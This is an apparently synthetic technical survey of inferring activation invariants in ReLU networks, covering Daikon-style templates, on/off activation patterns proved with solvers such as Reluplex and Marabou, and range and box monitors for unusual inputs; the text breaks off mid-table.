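# Inferring invariant properties of neural network activations

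## How invariants are inferred from observed runs

An invariant of a neural network's activations is a statement about the numbers inside the network that holds on every input in some stated set. Examples are "this neuron never exceeds 2" and "these two neurons are never active together". Nobody writes such statements down when building a network. Training adjusts the network until it gives good answers on examples, but it doesn't produce a specification against which an engineer could check the internal values. Ordinary programs have a milder version of this problem, since most programmers don't write invariants down either. About a quarter of a century ago, software engineers found a remedy that can also be applied to networks. They run the system on many inputs, record its internal values, and keep every statement of a suitable form that held in every run.

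### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In the networks considered here, the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A neuron is on when its activation is above zero and off when it is zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the activations of one hidden layer, listed in order, form a hidden vector with one coordinate per neuron.

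Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, explain their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and biases of zero:

$$N_{11} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad N_{12} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$N_{21} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,N_{11} - 0.2\,N_{12}), \qquad N_{22} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5\,N_{11} + 0.1\,N_{12})$$

The two outputs are y1 = N21 − N22 and y2 = N22 − N21, and the network predicts class 1 when y1 is larger. For the input (1, −1), the first layer computes 1 − (−1) = 2 and 1 + (−1) = 0, so its hidden vector is (2, 0). The second layer computes 0.5 · 2 = 1 and −0.5 · 2 = −1, and ReLU turns the negative value into zero, which gives (1, 0). The outputs are y1 = 1 and y2 = −1, so the network predicts class 1.

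One pass of one input through the network, with the activations recorded, is a run. Gopinath and colleagues use five inputs for their illustration, and the weights give these activations:

| Input (x1, x2) | N11 | N12 | N21 | N22 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
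| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An invariant is different from invariance, a property with its own large literature. A representation has invariance when transforming the input leaves the representation unchanged, as when shifting a photograph two pixels to the left does not change the hidden vector. Formally, h(T(x)) = h(x) for every transformation T in some family. Checking this requires runs on both x and T(x), whereas a single run can violate an invariant. The small network has an example of each. Because its biases are zero, doubling an input doubles every activation and leaves every neuron on or off as before, so its on/off statuses have invariance under positive rescaling. Gopinath and colleagues, however, call their if-then statements "invariance properties" of the network. In what follows, "invariant" always means a statement about recorded values.

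### Daikon's procedure

Daikon is the standard tool for inferring invariants of ordinary programs. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) described its procedure in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, and it needs very little change to apply to a neural network.

A user first chooses where to record. Daikon records at program points, which Daikon (2025), the tool's user manual, defines as specific places in the source code, usually the entry and exit of a procedure. At each point, the tool records the variables in scope and looks for relations among them. In a network, the natural counterpart is the end of a layer, or the ends of several layers together if the user wants to find relations between layers. The method doesn't require source code. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*,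 note that Daikon also reads spreadsheets, so activations can be supplied as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.

Then the user runs the inputs. Each run contributes a sample, meaning one value for every recorded variable.

Candidate invariants are made by filling in templates, which are formulas with gaps for variables and constants, such as x ≤ b. Daikon, which had 75 templates in 2007, tries each one on every variable, pair or triple of variables that fits. Some of the constants have to be computed from the data. For example, a linear relation z = ax + by + c has three unknown coefficients, so three independent samples determine them, and each later sample tests the resulting relation.

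Daikon starts by presuming every candidate true. It then checks the samples one at a time and permanently removes any candidate that a sample contradicts. Because most candidates are removed early, the computation needed tends to grow with the number that survive rather than the number Daikon started with. The table below follows one or two candidates from each template that matters for activations through the five runs, in the order given above.

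| Template | Candidate | Fate over the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, x = a | N22 = 0 | Holds twice, fails at (0, 1) |
| Lower bound, x ≥ a | N21 ≥ 0 | Survives (ReLU guarantees it) |
| Upper bound, x ≤ b | N11 ≤ 2 | Survives |
| Equality, x = y | N12 = N22 | Holds at (0, −1), where both are 0; fails at (1, 0) |
| Linear relation, z = ax + by + c | N21 = 0.3 N11 − 0.2 N12 + 0.2 | Fits three runs exactly, fails at (4, 3) |
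| Implication, if A then B | If N21 > 0, then N22 = 0 | Survives |
| Implication, if A then B | If N21 = 0, then N22 > 0 | Survives |

Daikon finds implications by splitting the samples on some condition and looking for ordinary invariants within each part. A few conditions are built in, such as which return statement a procedure reached, and the user can supply others in a file. For a network, the obvious one to supply is whether a neuron is on.

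Splitting the runs also helps recover the linear relation. No choice of coefficients fits all five runs, because ReLU makes the function nonlinear. On the three runs in which N21 is on, the template returns N21 = 0.5 N11 − 0.2 N12, which is the true formula. But three samples are just enough to determine three coefficients, so none remains to test the answer, and the wrong relation in the table also appeared to hold after three runs.

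Before printing anything, Daikon removes statements that follow from others. If two variables agree in every sample, it reports each further fact about only one of them. In the network, N11 ≥ N21 holds in all five runs, and together with N21 ≥ 0 it implies that N21 is off whenever N11 is off, so listing that separately would be redundant. According to Ernst and colleagues, such shortcuts eliminate 99% of the invariants that a naive version would have to check. A statistical filter drops candidates that could easily have arisen by chance, and Daikon prints the rest.

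### The same record, three different truths

Daikon prints likely invariants, which are candidates that no recorded run has contradicted but nobody has proved. Three of the surviving candidates from the small network show how uncertain they can be.

- N21 and N22 are never both on.
- N11 is at most 2.
- At least one of N21 and N22 is on.

No input turns on both N21 and N22. If both were on, then 0.5 N11 − 0.2 N12 > 0 and −0.5 N11 + 0.1 N12 > 0. Adding these gives −0.1 N12 > 0, which is impossible because N12 is never negative.

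The bound on N11 fails at (3, 0), where N11 = 3. The bound describes the five inputs rather than the network, since the largest value of x1 − x2 among them was 2. The template for small sets of values does even worse here. It produces "N11 is 0, 1 or 2", which also holds on all five runs but fails at (1.5, 0).

Invariants inferred from runs of ordinary programs routinely include artefacts of the test inputs. In 2001, Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a textbook program that sums an array, using 100 random arrays of between 7 and 13 elements. Daikon recovered the textbook's specification. It also reported that the variable N always equals the length of the array, a condition that the program needs and the textbook had left out. But it reported that N lies between 7 and 13 as well. When the researchers drew the arrays from a different distribution, invariants specific to the first set of tests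 no longer appeared. In the 2007 paper, Daikon reports that a stack never contains a null element, because the tests never pushed one. This result is useful for exposing a gap in the tests, as the researchers note, but it doesn't establish that the stack can never contain null.

"At least one of N21 and N22 is on" is the easiest of the three to mistake for an invariant, because it looks like a fact about wiring and contains no suspicious constant. It fails at (2, 1), where N11 = 1 and N12 = 3. The two sums in the second layer are then −0.1 and −0.2, so both neurons are off and the two outputs tie at zero. The property fails throughout a narrow wedge around (2, 1), where N12 is between 2.5 and 5 times N11, and throughout a quarter of the plane on the left, around inputs like (−1, 0), where the first layer is already off. All five recorded inputs have x1 ≥ 0, so none of them is inside that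 quarter.

All five runs in the table are consistent with all three statements, so nobody could tell from the table which one is true. More runs would help rule out the false ones. A single input from the left quarter would contradict "at least one is on", and almost any larger input would violate the bound. But no number of runs would prove the true statement, which was proved from the weights.

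### From likely to proved

A proved invariant is one that a solver or an algebraic derivation has shown to hold on every input in the stated set. Denmat, Gotlieb and Ducassé (2005), in *Proving or Disproving Likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning*, illustrate the step from likely to proved with a short C function. It takes two numbers, n and r, and returns r + 1 if n is positive and odd, and r otherwise. They gave Daikon 25 test cases that exercised every branch and ran the function's loop up to 454 times. Daikon reported that the result is never below r, that the result is 0 whenever r is 0, and that r is 0 whenever the result is 0. Only the first claim is true. When n = 1, starting from r = 0 gives 1, which disproves the second claim, and starting from r = −1 gives 0, which disproves the third. Evidently no test case had such a combination.

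Their method translates the program into a system of constraints, adds the negation of the candidate, and uses a solver to search for a solution. Any solution is an actual run that violates the candidate, which gives the user a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the invariant holds. The solver may also take too long to finish, which leaves the question open. Other combinations of tools can do only part of this. Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, paired Daikon with the checker ESC/Java, which can confirm a candidate but, as Denmat and colleagues point out, cannot refute one, because a failed proof may only mean that the checker lacked some auxiliary assumption.

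For ReLU networks, Gopinath and colleagues use Reluplex as the solver, a program that decides whether any input to such a network satisfies given constraints. They call a pattern "likely", in Daikon's sense, when it fits all the recorded data but the solver has not yet checked it. Where that check would take too much computation, they allow for validating the pattern on inputs held back from the inference instead. This adds more runs, so it can increase confidence in the pattern but cannot prove it.

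Estimates of how often likely invariants of programs are true vary widely. Ernst and colleagues reported in 2007 that ESC/Java could prove over 95% of the invariants Daikon proposed for a set of Java programs. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, examined 50 Daikon invariants from six large open-source Java projects and judged 38 of them, or 76%, to be false in general. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because the first counts what a checker could prove and the second relies on two reviewers' reading of the code, with a third settling disagreements. The 2026 sample is also small, and on three of the six projects Daikon had to work from a thinned recording, which can leave false candidates in the results. Still, Ernst is an author of both studies and has no obvious motive to understate Daikon's accuracy. The safer conclusion is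 that the share of true invariants depends heavily on the program and its tests, and that a good figure from one setting should not be assumed to hold in another.

The 2026 paper also presents the current state of the parent technique. Its tool, Oca, replaces the templates with a large language model, which reads a method's source code and proposes up to five candidates for each entry or exit, as arbitrary Java expressions. Oca inserts them into the program, runs the project's existing tests, and keeps each candidate that the tests reach at least once and never falsify. In one example, a method converts a value to a target type, and Oca found that if the value already has a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. For the same method, Daikon found only that one field had not changed. On average, 28% of Oca's surviving invariants called a method specific to the project, which Daikon's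 templates cannot express. In the blinded review, 9 of 50 Oca invariants were false in general, compared with 38 for Daikon. When the invariants were used as checks against 25 known bugs, Oca's exposed 9 and Daikon's exposed 4. These samples are too small to give precise percentages, but the gap between 38 and 9 is not due to chance.

It is unclear how much of this approach would carry over to neural networks. Oca was evaluated only on Java, and its prompts contain source code, with names and types that programmers chose for their meaning. A weight matrix contains nothing comparable for a language model to read. The falsification step is the same as in 2001, so a false candidate still survives if the tests never reach an input that violates it.

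### Conditional invariants

"N21 and N22 are never both on" makes a claim about every input. Many of the statements that people want from a network are conditional: if the activations fit this pattern, then the output is that. Gopinath and colleagues write the form as

$$\forall X:\ \sigma(X) \Rightarrow P(F(X))$$

where F(X) is the network's output on input X, σ is a list of neurons required to be on or off with the others left free, and P is some property of the output, such as "the prediction is class 1". In the small network, let σ require that N11 is on and N12 is off. Then N21 = 0.5 N11, which is positive, and N22 = 0, so y1 exceeds y2 and the network predicts class 1. Two of the five runs, (0, −1) and (1, −1), fit the pattern, and the short calculation extends the claim to every input with x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

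A conditional invariant applies only to inputs that fit its condition, which makes it easier to satisfy, and it can be true simply because no input fits. For example, a solver would confirm that "if N21 and N22 are both on, the network predicts class 2" is true for every input, because no input ever turns both neurons on. A proof alone therefore does not make a conditional invariant interesting, and one also has to know how many inputs fit the condition. Gopinath and colleagues contrast their invariants, which are meant to describe the network, with those of NIC, a detector of maliciously altered inputs, which describe how the network behaves on one particular collection of normal inputs. For a detector, "N11 is at most 2" might be a reasonable invariant if normal inputs keep N11 below 2. The input (3, 0) would then be a reason for suspicion rather than a refutation.

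Researchers who infer invariants from activations differ over which form of statement to look for. Some use on/off patterns as conditions for an output, some record the range of values that each neuron takes, and some train a second model, instead of using a fixed formula, to draw a boundary around the recorded activations. They disagree about whether equalities and linear relations, which Daikon finds throughout ordinary programs, also hold among neurons, and about how ranges and boundaries change when a hidden vector has thousands of coordinates instead of two. They also disagree about how much a finite number of runs can support, and about which invariants still hold when the inputs come from a different source or somebody changes the model.

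## On/off patterns of neurons as conditions for an output

An on/off pattern keeps only one bit per neuron, so an activation of 0.01 counts the same as an activation of 700. Despite this loss of information, Gopinath and colleagues start from the claim that the on/off statuses capture "a significant part (if not all) of the logic" of a feed-forward network. For ReLU networks, there is a good argument for this claim.

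### The argument for on and off

ReLU either keeps a neuron's weighted sum or replaces it with zero. Both operations are linear, and a chain of linear steps is itself linear, so if the on/off status of every neuron is known, the whole network can be replaced with a single linear formula in the inputs. The network is nonlinear only because neurons can switch status from one input to another. Two inputs that produce the same statuses go through the same arithmetic, much as two runs of a program that take the same branches execute the same instructions.

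A pattern that fixes a neuron as on or off also makes the solver's work easier, because the solver no longer has to consider both cases for that neuron. The solver's main difficulty is that the number of cases can double with every neuron that could be either on or off.

There is also evidence that inputs of the same kind put many neurons in the same on/off state. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, studied a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Each of 751 neurons was in the same state for at least 99% of the images of a zero.

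This argument is incomplete because the formula's result still depends on the input, even when the neurons' on/off statuses determine which formula applies. In the small network with two inputs, (1, 0) and (4, 3) both turn on N11 and N12, but the network puts them in different classes. A pattern must include enough neurons from the right layers to guarantee an output.

### Support and minimality

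Formally, a pattern σ is a partial function from the network's neurons to {on, off}, and an input X satisfies it when

$$\sigma(X)\ \equiv\ \bigwedge_{N \in on(\sigma)} N(X) > 0\ \ \wedge \bigwedge_{N \in off(\sigma)} N(X) = 0$$

As before, σ implies an output property P if P holds for every such input.

The support of a pattern is the probability that an input from a given distribution satisfies it. Nobody knows that distribution for real images, so researchers count the recorded inputs that satisfy the pattern. A pattern is minimal if removing the condition on any one of its neurons would mean it no longer guarantees the output. Minimality is useful because removing a condition never lowers the support. A minimal pattern is not necessarily the shortest possible one, since removing conditions in a different order may lead to a different minimal pattern.

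For networks too large for a solver to handle, Gopinath and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee that P holds with probability at least τ among the inputs that satisfy σ.

### The shape of the region

Suppose a pattern fixes every neuron up to some layer. A first-layer neuron is on exactly when w · x + b > 0, which is one side of a flat boundary in the input space. With all the first-layer statuses fixed, each activation in that layer is either zero or a linear function of x. The sums in the second layer are then linear in x too, so each status there adds another flat boundary, and so on upwards. The inputs that satisfy the pattern are those on the correct side of every boundary:

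$$W_i \cdot x + b_i > 0 \ \text{ for each neuron on}, \qquad W_j \cdot x + b_j \le 0 \ \text{ for each neuron off}$$

Such a region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the network is linear within it. In the small network, the input (1, 0) turns on N11, N12 and N21 and leaves N22 off. The four inequalities reduce to −x1 < x2 < 3x1/7, a wedge in which y1 = 0.3x1 − 0.7x2.

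A pattern at a single later layer can cover a non-convex region, because it doesn't fix which earlier neurons are on or off. Each combination of earlier statuses gives a convex region, possibly empty, and the pattern covers the union of these regions. For example, "N21 and N22 are both off" holds at (2, 1), where both first-layer neurons are on, and at (−2, 1), where both are off. It fails at the midpoint, (0, 1), where N22 is on with a value of 0.1. The pattern covers two separate wedges that meet only at the origin.

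Convex regions are convenient because linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find a box inside one, and a person can read the box as a range for each input variable. An engineer can also construct a convex region that implies class 1 without running a solver. The engineer takes any input that the network assigns to class 1, records the on/off status of every neuron, and adds the linear condition that class 1 has the highest score.

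Gopinath and colleagues warn that such a region may have little support, containing only the original input and a few close neighbours. Patterns at one layer usually have more support because they can include inputs that look different but that the network treats alike. The layer must be chosen carefully, though, because a pattern too close to the output may amount to little more than the prediction itself.

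### Two methods of extraction

Gopinath and colleagues give one method for each kind of pattern. For patterns that fix whole layers from the input upwards, they start with a single input and the on/off status of every neuron on that input. They use Reluplex to check whether those statuses imply the output property. If they do, they drop the conditions on the last hidden layer and check again, then do the same for the layer before it, until the implication no longer holds. They then restore the conditions on that layer and try to drop them one neuron at a time. This takes at most n + m calls to the solver, where n is the number of layers and m the size of the largest, whereas an exhaustive search would have to consider exponentially many patterns. Starting from (1, −1) in the small network, the method drops the conditions on the second layer but cannot drop those on the first, so it returns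 "N11 on, N12 off".

For patterns at one layer, they use decision trees, which need recorded runs instead of repeated solver calls. They run many inputs through the network, recording which neurons in the layer are on and whether the output has the property. A standard algorithm then builds a tree of "is this neuron on?" questions, chosen to separate inputs with the property from those without. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern, and they discard any path that inputs of both kinds follow. In the small network, they discard "N11 on, N12 on" because (1, 0) and (4, 3) both follow that path but only one has the property.

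The surviving patterns are likely invariants, and Gopinath and colleagues use the solver to try to prove them, starting with those with the most support. If the solver finds a counterexample, they fix more neurons, which makes the pattern easier to prove because it covers fewer inputs. They first add every neuron in the layer that had the same status on all the recorded inputs that fit the pattern. If the proof fails again, they fix every neuron in the layer to its status on a single input, and if that fails too, they drop the pattern.

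### Aircraft advisories

The most substantial test in the 2019 paper is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One implementation uses 45 small networks, which take the distance, angles and speeds of a drone and an intruder and choose one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 inputs to analyse one of these networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Building the trees took about 45 seconds per layer.

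The paper reports 25 layer patterns, but 25 is the number of rows in its table, one for each combination of five layers and five advisories. The rows contain 44,971 patterns in total, and the number of inputs that each pattern fits varies widely. One pattern at layer 5 for "clear of conflict" fits 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. At the same layer, the 776 patterns for "weak left" fit 3,742 inputs in total, an average of fewer than five each.

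The solver could not prove the large pattern in the form the tree produced. After two rounds of strengthening, it found a proof within five minutes, and the version that Gopinath and colleagues used in later proofs fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. They do not report how many inputs that version covers, and the figure of 109,417 applies to the original, unproved pattern. A condition on 48 of 50 neurons is also much less compact than the rules the method is meant to produce.

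From the same pattern, Gopinath and colleagues derived 3,600 convex input properties and proved all of them, at about a minute each. The properties came from 5,532 of the recorded inputs, so each proof covered about one and a half recorded inputs on average. This average understates the value of the properties a little, because each region also contains infinitely many unrecorded inputs and some of the regions were informative. From a pattern at layer 2, they found that for one distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft don't affect the "clear of conflict" advisory. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them.

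Patterns can also shorten other people's proofs. To prove that every input in a region A receives advisory B, one can prove that A implies a pattern σ, which involves only the layers up to σ, and then that σ implies B. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties that earlier researchers had given directly to Reluplex:

| Property | Direct proof | Recorded inputs in A that fit the pattern | Proof with the pattern |
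|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 195 of 195 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | No answer after 12 hours | 5,276 of 7,618 | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | About 5 hours | 256 of 441 | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the proof of the first property follows the recipe. It took five minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern implies the advisory and two to prove that the region implies the pattern. For the other two properties, the pattern missed between 30% and 42% of the recorded inputs in the region. Gopinath and colleagues therefore split A into the convex regions of the inputs that fit the pattern and the remainder, and proved the pieces separately. They ran these proofs in parallel, and the last times in the table are for the slowest job, so those times understate the total computation. For these two properties, the pattern mainly supplied a good way to divide the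 problem, but this still led to a proof of property 2, which previously had no answer.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Gopinath and colleagues first used a simple network with ten layers of ten neurons because Reluplex could handle it. They extracted 22 patterns from single images and eight from layers.

The 22 patterns had support ranging from one image to 3,904. The pattern with the most support was for the digit 6 and fixed the first layer and one neuron of the second. In one of the worst cases, for a 9, the greedy method freed no neurons and returned all 100. The layer patterns did better, with one for zero fixing six of the ten neurons in layer 7 and fitting 5,333 images. The researchers also sampled new images from the regions these patterns define. Those from single-image patterns resembled the original, while those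 from a layer pattern showed the same digit in different handwriting.

Failed proofs were also useful, because a counterexample is an input that follows the same pattern as correctly classified images but gets a different label. Somebody could use such an input to fool the network.

Some applications need only measured accuracy, not a proof. On a larger MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues recorded patterns over 4,608 neurons at an early layer and kept those that predicted the class correctly at least 98% of the time on separate validation images. They didn't prove any of these patterns. When a new image fitted one, they returned that pattern's class immediately and skipped the remaining layers. This cut running time by 22% and reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

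### One pattern for a whole class

The decision trees produce thousands of patterns, most of them tiny. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) looked instead for a single pattern per class that spans all the layers. They call this a neural activation pattern and wanted to use it as a specification, a statement of what the network ought to do.

They objected that verification normally covers only small neighbourhoods of known images. For example, a solver might prove that changing each pixel of an image by at most 0.05 cannot change the predicted digit. But even the two closest MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so proving this for every training image would still not cover a new image.

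To find the pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues choose a tolerance δ and measure the fraction of the class's training images for which each neuron is on. If the fraction is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on. If it is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off. Otherwise, the neuron can be either on or off.

Allowing exceptions has an unexpected effect. With δ = 1, a single unusual image is enough to free a neuron. With δ = 0.99, a neuron can deviate on 1% of the images and remain in the pattern, so more neurons qualify and the pattern becomes stricter. Different neurons deviate on different images, and across hundreds of neurons these exceptions add up. For the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, the counts were:

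| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou, a newer solver for the same kind of question as Reluplex, proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows this pattern as a 1, not just inputs close to a particular image. The proof covers 959 of the 1,135 test images, or 84%. Geng and colleagues give 84% in their summary as a figure for MNIST, but it applies only to the digit 1. This is still the best single result for on/off patterns as conditions, because the statement is proved and also has large support.

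They also asked whether one input could follow the patterns of two digits, which would make the patterns contradict each other. At δ = 1, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no such input exists for any pair.

Patterns can also be combined with neighbourhoods. Geng and colleagues took seven images for which an attacker could change the prediction within a small neighbourhood. When they considered only inputs that also followed the class pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven safe for pixel changes up to 0.05, and six of them up to 0.3. The network itself is no more robust, because the attacks still work on inputs that don't follow the pattern. A user benefits only by checking each new input against the pattern and distrusting the prediction when the input doesn't fit.

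The results were weaker on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. No usable pattern existed at δ = 1. At δ = 0.9, with pixel changes up to 0.12, the solver succeeded on three of seven images, and it checked each image against only one wrong category.

A proof of this kind establishes what the network predicts, which may not be the correct label. Xu (2024), in *Understanding Neural Networks Properties by Testing and Specification Mining*, shows MNIST test images that the network misclassifies and that also follow the pattern for the wrong digit. For such images, a proof based on the pattern would guarantee the wrong prediction.

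### Removing neurons from the pattern

The class patterns include many neurons that the proof may not need. Geng and colleagues looked for minimal patterns in 2024, relying on the fact that fixing more neurons can never turn a true implication false. Their basic algorithm starts from the pattern at δ = 0.99, frees one neuron at a time, and uses Marabou to check whether the implication still holds. If it does, the neuron stays free. The algorithm calls Marabou once for every neuron in the pattern.

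Two faster versions give up some of the reduction. One frees a random batch of neurons at a time. The other generates attack images first, keeps only the neurons whose status differs between an attack image and the class pattern, and calls the solver at the end. For the digit 0 on the same network of 1,024 neurons, the results were:

| Method | Neurons fixed | Solver calls | Test images covered |
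|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random batches | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Attack images first | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Nearly complete coverage of a digit is impressive, but part of the gain over 71.5% may come from a low starting figure, since the 2022 paper found that 79% of the test images of a zero followed the pattern with the same network and tolerance. The 2024 paper also accepts either of two proofs, one over all inputs that follow the pattern and one restricted to the neighbourhood of a reference image, so we can't infer from coverage alone how large a region the solver has verified.

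Whether a pattern is minimal also depends on the solver. If Marabou gave no answer within five minutes, the method kept the neuron in the pattern, even if the proof didn't need it. A pattern of 480 neurons is still far too long for a person to interpret. The patterns were shorter on a smaller network that classifies breast tumours, where the method reduced one from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of test cases from 81% to 95%.

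A single pattern may not be enough for some classes. In an illustration with ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues found that the pattern for "weak left" covered 26% of the region where that advisory applies, and 32% after they removed unnecessary neurons. The region has an irregular shape, and the rest of it would need other patterns.

Proving these patterns is still infeasible for large networks. Geng and colleagues examined layers with 8,192 neurons in VGG-19, an image classifier, but could only estimate patterns from attack images and test them on data. The patterns covered about 40% of the training images in their classes, and none of the attack images followed the pattern of its original class. But the attacks aimed only to change the prediction. An attacker who knew about the pattern would also try to satisfy it, so this result is weak evidence of security.

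### Boolean monitors

If a proof is impossible, one can still check whether a new input produces an on/off pattern similar to those from the training data. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built monitors that do this. After training, they run the training data through the network again and store, for each class, the pattern at a chosen layer for every correctly classified input. During operation, the monitor compares the new input's pattern with those stored for the predicted class and raises a warning if none is similar.

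Similarity here means Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two lists of bits differ. With a permitted distance of 2, an input passes if its statuses differ from some stored list in at most two neurons. Cheng and colleagues represent the stored lists as a Boolean function, using a binary decision diagram, which is a compact graph of yes/no questions. To extend the set by a distance of one, they add, for each neuron, every list that differs from a stored one only in that neuron.

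The right distance depends on the layer. In the small network, the three recorded inputs of class 1 give two first-layer lists, "on, off" and "on, on". The monitor would warn about the other two lists if the distance were zero, but with a distance of one it would accept all four and never warn.

Permitting a larger Hamming distance always lets more inputs through, whereas permitting more exceptions per neuron in neural activation patterns adds conditions and makes the pattern stricter. The monitor's set of lists also records which statuses occurred together, which a single class pattern does not.

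Cheng and colleagues reported that, with a suitable distance, the warnings flagged a significant portion of the misclassified test images with few false alarms. A warning means only that no similar training input exists, so the prediction may still be right. The absence of a warning doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either.

### Thresholds other than zero

The argument for on/off patterns depends on ReLU, where a neuron switches from one linear formula to another at zero. Many newer networks, including most language models, use smooth activation functions. One can still record whether each value is positive, but zero is then just one possible threshold among many, because fixing all the signs no longer makes the network linear.

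In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) respond to this by learning the threshold from the data. Their tool uses the decision-tree method from 2019, but its conditions can be thresholds, such as "this neuron is at most 5.02", as well as on or off. It sends the resulting rules to Marabou.

In the paper's MNIST example, 917 training images satisfy an on/off rule for the digit 2, and the rule was right for 95% of the test images that satisfied it. The verifier Marabou proved that inputs covered by the rule cannot be classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. It ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, so the rule is only partly proved.

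A threshold rule for the digit 5 fits 4,332 training images, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The proof covers only inputs whose pixels, and whose activations at the layer the rule applies to, stay between the lowest and highest values recorded for images that fit the rule. That layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, and appears to be the network's output. The rule requires the neuron for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other neuron except the one for 9 to be at most 1,778.3. It is therefore close to the trivial rule that the network predicts 5 when 5 has the highest score, which is the kind of rule Gopinath and colleagues warned about in 2019.

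The same paper applies the tool to CLIP, a vision-language model, and here all the evidence comes from data. OpenAI built CLIP to match pictures with captions, and it can classify a picture by selecting the best caption. Gopinath and colleagues took 400 pictures of cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified. They recorded 263,168 activations for each picture at one layer and looked for rules that would distinguish the two groups.

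They found a rule with six thresholds that was right about every training picture it covered. On the held-back pictures, it was right 66.99% of the time when it indicated a correct classification. Their figures imply that 100 of the 149 held-back pictures were correctly classified, so predicting a correct classification for every picture would have been right 67.1% of the time. The rule for misclassified pictures found 4 of the 49 errors and raised 7 false alarms.

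The results on the held-back pictures don't support Gopinath and colleagues' view that these rules are promising. They then looked for separate rules for cars and trucks, a harder task, and the scores fell. On the held-back pictures, these rules were right about 59% of the time when they indicated a correctly classified car or truck, and they also found only 4 of the 49 errors. With hundreds of thousands of activations and 348 training pictures, a decision tree will almost always find thresholds that separate the groups, so a perfect record on the training pictures is almost no evidence for a rule.

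## Value ranges recorded for each neuron

An on/off pattern doesn't record how large an activation is. The simplest template that includes size is a pair of bounds, the lowest and highest values that a neuron took in the recorded runs. Daikon infers the same kind of bound for program variables, such as "N lies between 7 and 13".

Ranges take very little memory and computation to record and check. A layer of d neurons needs 2d numbers, however many runs there are. Processing another run means comparing each activation with its two bounds and moving a bound if the activation lies beyond it, so the runs don't have to be stored. Checking a new input takes at most 2d comparisons and no solver. The template doesn't depend on ReLU, so it also suits networks with smooth activation functions.

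The method also returns a range for every neuron of every network, because a single counterexample eliminates an equality between two neurons but only widens a range. Finding a range is therefore not a discovery in itself. Like "N11 is at most 2" in the small network, a range describes the recorded inputs as much as the network. Researchers have therefore used ranges mainly for purposes that don't require them to hold for every input. Some use them to warn about unusual inputs, and others to limit the damage when something pushes an activation to an abnormal value.

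### The box monitor

A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data, even when the input belongs to none of them. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe a monitor that runs alongside the network and replaces its answer with "do not know" in such cases. They assume that hidden vectors from layers near the output are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes.

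To build the monitor, the method runs the training data through the trained network and collects the hidden vectors at a chosen layer, separately for each class, leaving out inputs that the network misclassifies. It then groups each class's vectors using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, so the method increases this number until the fit stops improving by more than a chosen amount. Finally, it puts the smallest possible box around each cluster. The box contains every vector whose coordinates each lie between the cluster's lowest and highest values for that coordinate.

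When the network predicts a class for a new input, the monitor checks only the boxes of that class. It accepts the prediction if the input's hidden vector is inside at least one of them and rejects it otherwise. To cover several layers, Henzinger and colleagues build a separate monitor for each layer and accept a prediction only if every monitor accepts it.

Building a box around m vectors takes time proportional to d × m, and checking whether a vector is inside takes time proportional to d. Memory use grows with the number of neurons and clusters but not with the amount of training data.

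The small network from earlier shows how this works. Its five runs give these boxes for the first hidden layer, with one cluster per class:

| Predicted class | Recorded vectors (N11, N12) | Range of N11 | Range of N12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
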